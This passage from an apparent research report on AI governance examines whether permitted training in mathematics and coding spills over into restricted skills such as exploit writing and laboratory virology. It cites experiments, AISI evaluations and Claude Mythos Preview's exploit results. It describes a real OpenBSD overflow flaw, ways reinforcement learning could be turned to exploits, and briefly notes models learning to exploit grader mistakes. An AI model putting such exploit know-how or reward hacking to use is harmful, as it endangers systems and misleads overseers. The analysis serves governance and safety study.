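| Mathematics questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions showed how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones. Code was unusually common both among the documents that helped with mathematics and among those that hurt.

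If exploitation works in the same way, data filtering could remove facts more easily than procedures. Few documents describe one product's secret weakness, so a developer can delete them. The procedure for tracing a value through a program appears in many tutorials, patches and forum answers, each of which contributes only a little. To remove it, a developer would have to delete much of the data that makes the model useful for programming.

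The study gives less support to the idea that practice in any kind of reasoning improves every other kind. A document's influence on slope questions mostly did not predict its influence on sums or equations. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that training on the output of simple algorithms improved different algorithmic skills depending on the type of algorithm. Debugging may transfer to exploitation because both involve tracing data, while practice in geometry transfers much less. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training text, so they could have missed some highly influential documents.

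### Inferring facts that no document states

Facts may be harder to remove than the influence study suggests, because a model can sometimes infer one from indirect evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 is Paris, but the training data did not include this fact or any cities within 2,000 km of Paris.

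When the researchers then asked for the real names of the five hidden cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the cities' countries and typical foods. It essentially failed when they put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, so it had probably learned the identities during fine-tuning. In other tests, models fine-tuned only on inputs and outputs of a simple function could write its definition, and models that had seen only individual coin flips could estimate the coin's bias.

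*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a related result, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code stated that its code was insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both results as examples of the same ability, inferring a common pattern from many separate training examples.

Rebuilding deleted knowledge about weapons or exploits would be much harder than identifying Paris, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about the city and only had to connect a new label to it. A filter that completely removes a subject also removes the background knowledge needed to make such a connection. The training sets were also built for the experiment, with about 5,000 examples for each city and little else. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable for complicated patterns, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely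 to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and current models are far more capable than either. Developers who filter their data should therefore test whether the finished model can answer questions about the deleted facts.

### Combining learned skills

A model that has learned all the components of an attack must still combine them in the right order, applying each step to the result of the one before. A model trained on every step may still fail at the whole task. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, researchers asked models to apply one separately learned function to the output of another. The models beat the baseline by only 6%, even though they had practised such combinations with other functions. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that it was crucial for a model to recognize that a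 task combines several skills and to match each skill to the right step.

Reinforcement learning seems to help models combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. With 8, 5, 3 and 2, for example, the player can make 15 as (8 − 5) × (3 + 2). After training, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with arrangements of brackets they had never seen. They did better on balanced expressions like (8 − 5) × (3 + 2) than on long chains such as 8 − (5 − (3 − 2)), which remained a weakness.

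*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems into single problems and trained models on them with reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested the models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of these, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the joined format, but practice on short combinations did carry over to longer ones. This is relevant to restricted skills because an exploit is a long combination of mostly ordinary steps.

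Small improvements in those steps can greatly raise the overall success rate. Suppose an attack has six independent steps and the model cannot retry any of them. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes 53%. Better debugging could therefore double the success rate without teaching the model anything specific to attacks. But if permitted training leaves one necessary step at 5%, the model will complete at most 5% of attacks, however well it does the other five.

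## Transfer through shared training techniques

Permitted work can also improve a restricted skill when developers reuse a training technique. For example, one developer might develop the technique on mathematics or debugging, and another might use it to train a model on exploits. Unlike transfer through shared representations, this can happen even if the two developers' models share no parameters.

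Suppose a company finds a better way to train models on mathematics and publishes it. The company's own model never practises exploits, and its exploit score stays level with the matched control's. A group elsewhere downloads an open model and trains it on exploit exercises. With the old method that model would have reached 30% on the exploit test, and with the published one it reaches 55%. The company's research has added 25 points to a restricted skill, but no test of the company's model could reveal this. To measure the effect, a tester has to keep the starting model, the exercises and the computation the same and change only the method:

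S(method) = R(exploit training, new method) − R(exploit training, old method)

The group's run is in-domain training, so a restricted list forbids it. But unless the list also covers research on the training method, the company can still make such runs more effective for anyone who breaks the rule.

### Learning from automatic checks

The clearest example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each attempt. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. The checker gives attempt i a reward R_i, and the training software compares it with the rest of the group:

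A_i = (R_i − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one.

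This calculation is the same for every subject. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, in programming it runs tests, and in capture-the-flag exercises it looks for the hidden string. A developer who has learned to keep training stable over long tasks and to run thousands of isolated practice computers at once can also apply those skills to training models on exploits.

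Researchers established the method on mathematics and instruction-following, then extended it to short programs and later to long software projects (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). Security developers are building similar training tasks. *CyberFactory* (2026) turns public vulnerability records into tasks that a computer can run and check, and trains a model on them to detect and patch flaws. Its purpose is defensive, but someone could adapt such tasks to reward working exploits. A survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), reports that existing security agents mostly find, exploit or fix vulnerabilities, and that work on several other defensive tasks is much less mature.

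This kind of training works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If all eight attempts fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% of groups give no signal for a model with a 10% chance of success, and 66% for a model with a 5% chance. The same formula gives more than 99% for a 0.1% chance. Permitted training that raised a model's exploit success from 0.1% to 5% would look harmless on a test, but the share of exploit exercises the model could learn from would rise from under 1% to 34%. Spillover within a model can thus prepare it for a training method that someone else supplies.

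Developers can also give partial credit. During training, Mehta and colleagues rewarded each attempt by the fraction of checks it passed. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, so better failed attempts still earned higher rewards than worse ones.

### Skills that need a laboratory or a judge

Reinforcement learning uses many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million graded answers. A computer can check that many answers against a key cheaply. Checking a result in a cell culture may take days, use up materials and fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice. Mehta and colleagues needed only about 14,000 attempts because their tasks were longer, but 14,000 laboratory experiments would still be a very large programme.

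Better training methods for mathematics should therefore improve exploit writing sooner than practical laboratory biology. A developer could train a model on a substitute for laboratory work, such as examination questions or a simulation, but how much of the improvement carries over to the laboratory depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real work.

Where success is a matter of human judgement, developers can train a second model to grade responses. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a small model to decide whether a science answer meant the same as the reference answer. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a grader for search tasks that learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Grading models let developers use reinforcement learning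 to train many more skills, but they make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of improving.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards from a grading model with rewards from an automatic checker. Training on chat requests with a grading model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Open-ended tasks needed the grading model, and progress on them levelled off when only a checker supplied the reward. Manipulating people, a restricted skill on several lists, is closer to the open-ended tasks, so methods that developers use to make chat replies more appealing may contribute more to it than methods from mathematics. However, the experiments covered only single replies and did not test manipulation.

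Some parts of AI research are easier to measure automatically than others. A program can measure whether a change made a model train faster, but it is harder for it to measure whether a research question was worth three months of work.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Most of the evidence about spillover within a model comes from experiments that train models on some harmless subjects and test them on others. Huan and colleagues, whose Transferability Index appeared earlier, trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One learned by reinforcement, and the other learned by imitation, through fine-tuning on correct solutions that a larger model had written. Both became much better at competition mathematics, with the reinforcement copy rising from 13.0% to 55.7% and the imitation copy to 52.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the reinforcement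 copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9%. The imitation copy also got much worse at following instructions, dropping from 69.2% to 42.3%.

The same mathematics problems thus raised programming skill under one method and lowered it under the other. A regulator who inspected only the subject of the training data would have predicted the same result for both. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics. Most did not transfer their gains to other areas, but those trained by reinforcement transferred more. The researchers attribute the difference to how much training alters a model, since imitation changed internal states and word choice more than reinforcement did.

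Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley later used mathematics problems from that study to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, 2025 experiment | Qwen3-14B, 2026 experiment | Gemma-3-12B, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
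| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The same training often affected the two models differently. Training on mathematics made Qwen3-14B better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Spillover measured in one model is therefore weak evidence about spillover in another.

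The planning scores also show how easily a tester can overestimate transfer. The untrained Qwen3-14B scored 10.7% in one laboratory and 54.3% in the other. Most of the 55-point gain in the earlier experiment probably came from learning to present answers in the required format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 13% to 65% after training on counterexamples. Its starting score was low largely because it did not follow the required answer format.

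Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. The six subjects were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on almost any of the six. Scores in logic, program prediction and tables rose much less unless the model was trained on those subjects directly. Even within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores less on harder benchmarks than on easier ones.

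Several open models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science did especially badly on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Three such models with 7 billion parameters scored 1% or less, while a model trained on all six subjects, including these puzzles, scored 39%. The near-zero scores may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, but mathematics training had clearly not given those models a usable skill at these puzzles.

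The researchers suggest that some subjects gained easily because they were common in the pretraining text, so training on other subjects only brought out what the model already knew. Public web text contains a lot about software security. If they are right, skill at writing exploits may respond to permitted training more like coding than like solving Zebra puzzles, at least when the developer has not filtered the pretraining data.

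### From games and coding tasks

Training can improve a skill that looks nothing like the training material. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves. The rules determine the winner, so scoring needs no answer key. After training on these games alone, Qwen3-4B-Base raised its average on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games instead raised the average only to 39.7%.

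Liu and colleagues found similar reasoning in games and mathematics. A model that lists the cases "fold" and "call" in poker may also split an equation into cases. This case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games they examined late in training and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations carried over less, appearing in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions.

Other models gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger one went from 60.4% to 61.8%. The biggest gains came in models that had only been pretrained, which had the most to learn about answering questions. Current commercial models have had far more training than any of these, so the ten-point gain is a poor guide to how much they would improve from training on games.

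Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores improved on all six outside coding benchmarks they used. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose command-line tasks include some in security, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where the model builds complete systems over several hours, it went from completing 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20.

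Mehta and colleagues also read attempts from before and after the training. On one benchmark, the original model's median failed attempt had already passed 86% of the relevant tests. The trained model was more careful about the rest, checking every requirement and looking for evidence that its work was wrong. One task asked for a program to unpack compressed files but provided no files to test it on, so the model first wrote a program to create some. They conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and not new knowledge of any subject.

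The same habits could help with exploits, which also fail if a single step is wrong. The results call for some caution because the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once. The small number of tasks makes the SWE-Marathon result especially uncertain. In an earlier project, the same group trained a model on office work, with no software tasks, and the model's score on a software benchmark rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

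### When transfer fails

Transfer seems to depend largely on whether an approach that succeeds in training also works on the new task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's solutions to 240 questions before and after mathematics training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that the original model had not tried in 16 attempts. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of 16 attempts.

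In their mathematical account of this, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use approaches that work on the training problems, both on those problems and on new ones that it represents in a similar way. The score on a new problem rises if one of these approaches is right for it. If none is, the score falls because training has made the model less likely to use the approaches it needs, even though it has lost no knowledge.

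*Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on visual puzzles and games, reports the same kind of failure. The largest losses came when models applied a default strategy that had worked in training but was wrong elsewhere. Training on varied categories of puzzle transferred best, while training on geometry transferred least and reduced performance in some other categories. Transfer between games with many turns was rarer and more fragile, which matters for exploits because they also take many steps.

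Training on harder problems in one skill can increase the loss in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on ordinary mathematics data with training on a selection of mostly harder problems. The harder set raised the competition mathematics score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, an easy programming benchmark, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. On a harder programming benchmark, the difference was only 0.4 points. A developer that trains one permitted skill as far as possible may therefore cause less spillover than one that trains on a broad mixture.

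Transfer between two subjects can also depend on which one the model trains on. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most useful subject to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other subjects, and the worst pairing was training on database queries and testing on mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that transfer varies sharply with the training subject. A regulator would need to test how training on debugging affects exploit skills, since the effect of exploit training on debugging could be quite different.

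For agents (models that take a series of actions), *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training transfers better from environments with more information to sort through and more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent sees also helps. Real debugging involves a lot of information and complex planning, so it may be a strong source of spillover. The evidence is still thin because most researchers test agents on tasks much like the ones they trained on, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out.

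### Gains without further training

Developers and users can also improve a model's restricted skill without changing its parameters. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call these improvements non-model gains. Their categories are more computation when the model is used, better surrounding software, and access to restricted assets. The second category includes some fine-tuning, the only one of these methods that changes parameters.

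*More computation* can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Gains on a whole benchmark are smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. In the Berkeley experiments, the original Qwen3-14B solved 19.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt, 42.7% with 16 and 63.1% with 1,024. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 97% with 16 attempts.

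Someone still has to recognize the successful attempt, so ease of checking matters here as it does in training. A working exploit is easy to recognize because the target program does what the attacker intended. Good plans for a laboratory experiment are harder to pick out. Permitted work can also produce better ways of combining attempts. Goemans and colleagues mention a technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

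*Surrounding software* gives a model tools, divides up its work and keeps track of what it has tried. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, both ordinary programming tools. According to Goemans and colleagues, Big Sleep was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's makers did not know about. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding assistant in 2025. Once somebody publishes a good design, others can easily copy it and use it with whatever model they have.

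*Restricted assets* are materials that the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data, unpublished information about pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. A model that cannot find a vulnerability may still be able to use its permitted skills in reading and programming to write an exploit when a user describes the flaw in the prompt. Few people hold such assets, which limits the danger, but developers cannot measure how much a model's abilities would increase with documents they have never seen.

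Goemans and colleagues present no measurements of their own, and they acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier, and in the programming test above, more than a third of the problems remained unsolved after 1,024 attempts. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of skill, even if the best performance still requires the best model. A model that scores 24% on an exploit test at release could pass a 35% threshold a year later with better software around it, without further training.

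## Do restricted skills rise with general ability in frontier models?

Most of the experiments described so far used models small enough to train several times. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, cost too much to train repeatedly, and public evidence about them consists mostly of test scores for finished products. Those scores show that models that are better at mathematics and programming are usually also better at hacking and at answering questions about dangerous biology. Developers have improved nearly everything at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of this pattern is spillover.

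### The general factor

A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others. Researchers summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores.

The usual method is principal component analysis. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of n benchmarks, then rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They look for the weights w, with squares that add up to 1, that make this sum differ as much as possible between models:

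G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, z₂ its score on the second, and so on. The variance of G divided by n is the share of all the variation that this one number captures. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be

(1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675, and a single number, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation in scores. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.675, one number would capture 70% of the variation, compared with 8% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. A large general factor therefore mostly restates that scores rise and fall together, without explaining why.

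*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a stronger pattern in 77 open models that had not been fine-tuned. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within a family of models built to the same recipe, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the first component by about the same amount, though that amount differed between families. The paper also used simple benchmarks and weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, and found that programming ability mattered most. A regulator could likewise use cheap tests to guess which models need an expensive hacking test.

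The pattern is weaker in the larger and more varied collection kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half the variation. Many models had not taken every test, so the analyst filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have affected the result. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time, the median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories.

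The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score that also works for models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind it, which resembles the item-response models that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. A model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of

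1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 73%. A computer fits C, D and a for all models and benchmarks together. Scores from models that took both an old benchmark and a new one show how the two difficulties compare.

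Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a restricted skill.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge and hacking

Ren and colleagues tested whether knowledge useful for weapons rises with the general factor. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for more dangerous ones. They calculated the rank correlations of models' WMDP scores with their general scores and with the amount of computation used to train them.

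| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Computer security | 86.0% | 85.7% |

The paper reports these figures with a minus sign because it scores the test for safety, so models with more hazardous knowledge score lower. If a general factor captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical benchmark in the set correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. The WMDP subjects are all close to that value, so hazardous knowledge tracked the general factor about as closely as a typical benchmark did.

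More capable models had more hazardous knowledge, but they did not improve on traits that depend on what a model is willing to do, such as reluctance to share that knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its refusals, had a correlation of −31% with the general score for one set written by people. More capable models were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

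These models date from 2024 or earlier and range from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Across a range this wide, almost any two measures of skill will be correlated. Another limitation is that WMDP tests knowledge, and a model can correctly answer questions about how attacks work without being able to carry one out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published newer results on practical skills in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 systems up to October 2025. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 they completed half. In 2025, a model also completed a task that usually requires more than ten years of experience, which no model had done before. Ordinary software skills rose over the same period. In late 2023, the best models almost never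 finished a software task that would take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time.

Researchers can compare how fast restricted skills and general ability grow by measuring the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that models complete half the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months for hacking since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering over the same period, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The similar growth is consistent with programming practice also improving hacking, but it could equally come from developers training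 models harder on both.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at hacking than its predecessors, and gave access only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, and that they were a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." If this is right, a ban on training models to write exploits would not have prevented these skills.

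The largest change was in turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The team also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

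One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, resembles the earlier example of the multiplication that wraps around. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of numbered bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. It compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another and checking the sign of the result. An attacker could make the subtraction overflow by reporting a start about two billion positions away. OpenBSD would then treat the same number as both below one limit and above another, write to an invalid address and crash.

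Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw using the program's source code, ordinary programming tools and a short request to look for a vulnerability. This work is code review and debugging, which the regulator in the example permits while restricting exploits. However, the result was only a crash, not control of the machine. Mythos Preview also found flaws in a video library and in software that runs virtual machines, but it did not manage to produce a working exploit for the virtual machine software.

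AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. In later tests reported by Help Net Security, Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

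Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to the review, some early comparisons found the two models nearly equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

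Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

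The clear improvement was thus in the attacker's last steps, which debugging seems least likely to teach. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results from a benchmark that scores those steps separately, using 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All the models could trigger the flaws, and those since Opus 4.6 could make some progress towards using them. With the benchmark's standard software, only Mythos Preview gained full control, in 21 of the 41 cases. On a broader benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits for the intended flaws, and Opus 4.6 wrote 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, and the creators of the first benchmark verified the results.

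### Spillover or direct training?

The same jump could have come from reinforcement learning on attacks, since exploits are easy to check and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already ran coding agents in isolated computers and had its own exploit tests, which its engineers could have turned into training tasks. When one skill improves much more than others, it is natural to suspect targeted training. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who pointed out that the model was no better at biology than its predecessor and called it "tuned to particular things." None of this proves that Anthropic trained the model on exploits.

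General capability also improved a lot, which weakens the argument from uneven scores. Anthropic describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the company made about half a year's normal progress in general capability in two months. Epoch AI measured the 7-month lead in hacking against the past trend in hacking, so part of that lead may reflect the general improvement.

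A model can also suddenly succeed at exploits without direct training, because small gains at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a six-step attack. If an exploit takes 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% would raise the share of finished exploits from about 1% to 36%. A moderate general improvement could therefore look like a new skill.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. GPT-5.5's similar result to Claude Mythos, a model from another company, fits that view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both companies could have added security tasks to their training at about the same time.

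The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement also does not rule out training on closely related tasks. A developer could include capture-the-flag exercises in a large mixture of coding tasks, or reward a model for producing an input that crashes a program as the first part of a repair exercise, and might regard this as ordinary coding practice. If the restricted skill is producing working exploits, the first is likely to be in-domain training and the second is very close to it.

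Anthropic's training records could settle most of this.

| Record | Evidence for spillover | Evidence for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning tasks and the rule for rewarding each one | No rewards for crashes, exploits or hidden strings | Many such rewards, over a large number of attempts |
| Training text | About as much exploit material as for Opus 4.6 | Much more exploit material |
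| Exploit scores of copies saved during training | A rise during ordinary coding practice | A rise soon after security tasks begin |
| A second training run without the security tasks | Most of the improvement remains | Most of the improvement disappears |

The matched control in the last row would give the best answer, but repeating all of a frontier model's training would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead repeat only the reinforcement learning from a saved copy, or use a smaller model. If the developer kept saved copies, testing those would be much cheaper.

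The records might also show that both explanations are partly right. Better general coding could have raised the success rate on attacks from almost nothing to the few percent that reinforcement learning needs, and a modest amount of practice on attacks would then have been enough to produce the rest of the jump. A regulator who banned that practice would have prevented part of the jump, but an outsider could still have trained the model the rest of the way at low cost.

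### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In biology, models have also outscored experts on written tests. People with doctorates scored about 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended questions that AISI wrote about experiment design, laboratory techniques and general biology. Models reached that level in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% in 2025. They also gave better advice than experts on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) contains practical troubleshooting questions about work with viruses.

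A model can also improve a novice's written work. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate would have been 54%.

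Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. On the trial's main measure, novices with access to language models did not do significantly better than novices without it.

The two results are compatible. A written protocol is feasible if it contains the essential steps in the right order, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models work. To carry one out, a novice also has to keep cells free of contamination, handle tiny volumes accurately and notice when something looks wrong. A model's score on a troubleshooting test depends on questions that already describe the problem well, but a novice who does not notice a problem will not describe it to the model.

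Models can also fail to combine steps that they can do separately. AISI tested them on designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even from general instructions, but struggled to complete a design and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order.

A model may help people even if a trial finds no significant effect, particularly if the task is so hard that few people finish it. If 4 of 75 people succeed without a model and 8 of 75 succeed with one, the success rate has doubled, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The Hong trial also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out a benefit from newer ones.

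A rising test score is better evidence about some restricted skills than about others. A test of exploits can cover the whole task, because a computer can run the exploit and record the result, while a written virology test covers only the part of the work that can be tested in writing. If permitted training raised a model's virology score by 20 points, that would be real spillover into the test, but the effect on what a novice using the model can do in a laboratory might be far smaller.

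### Why correlation is not spillover

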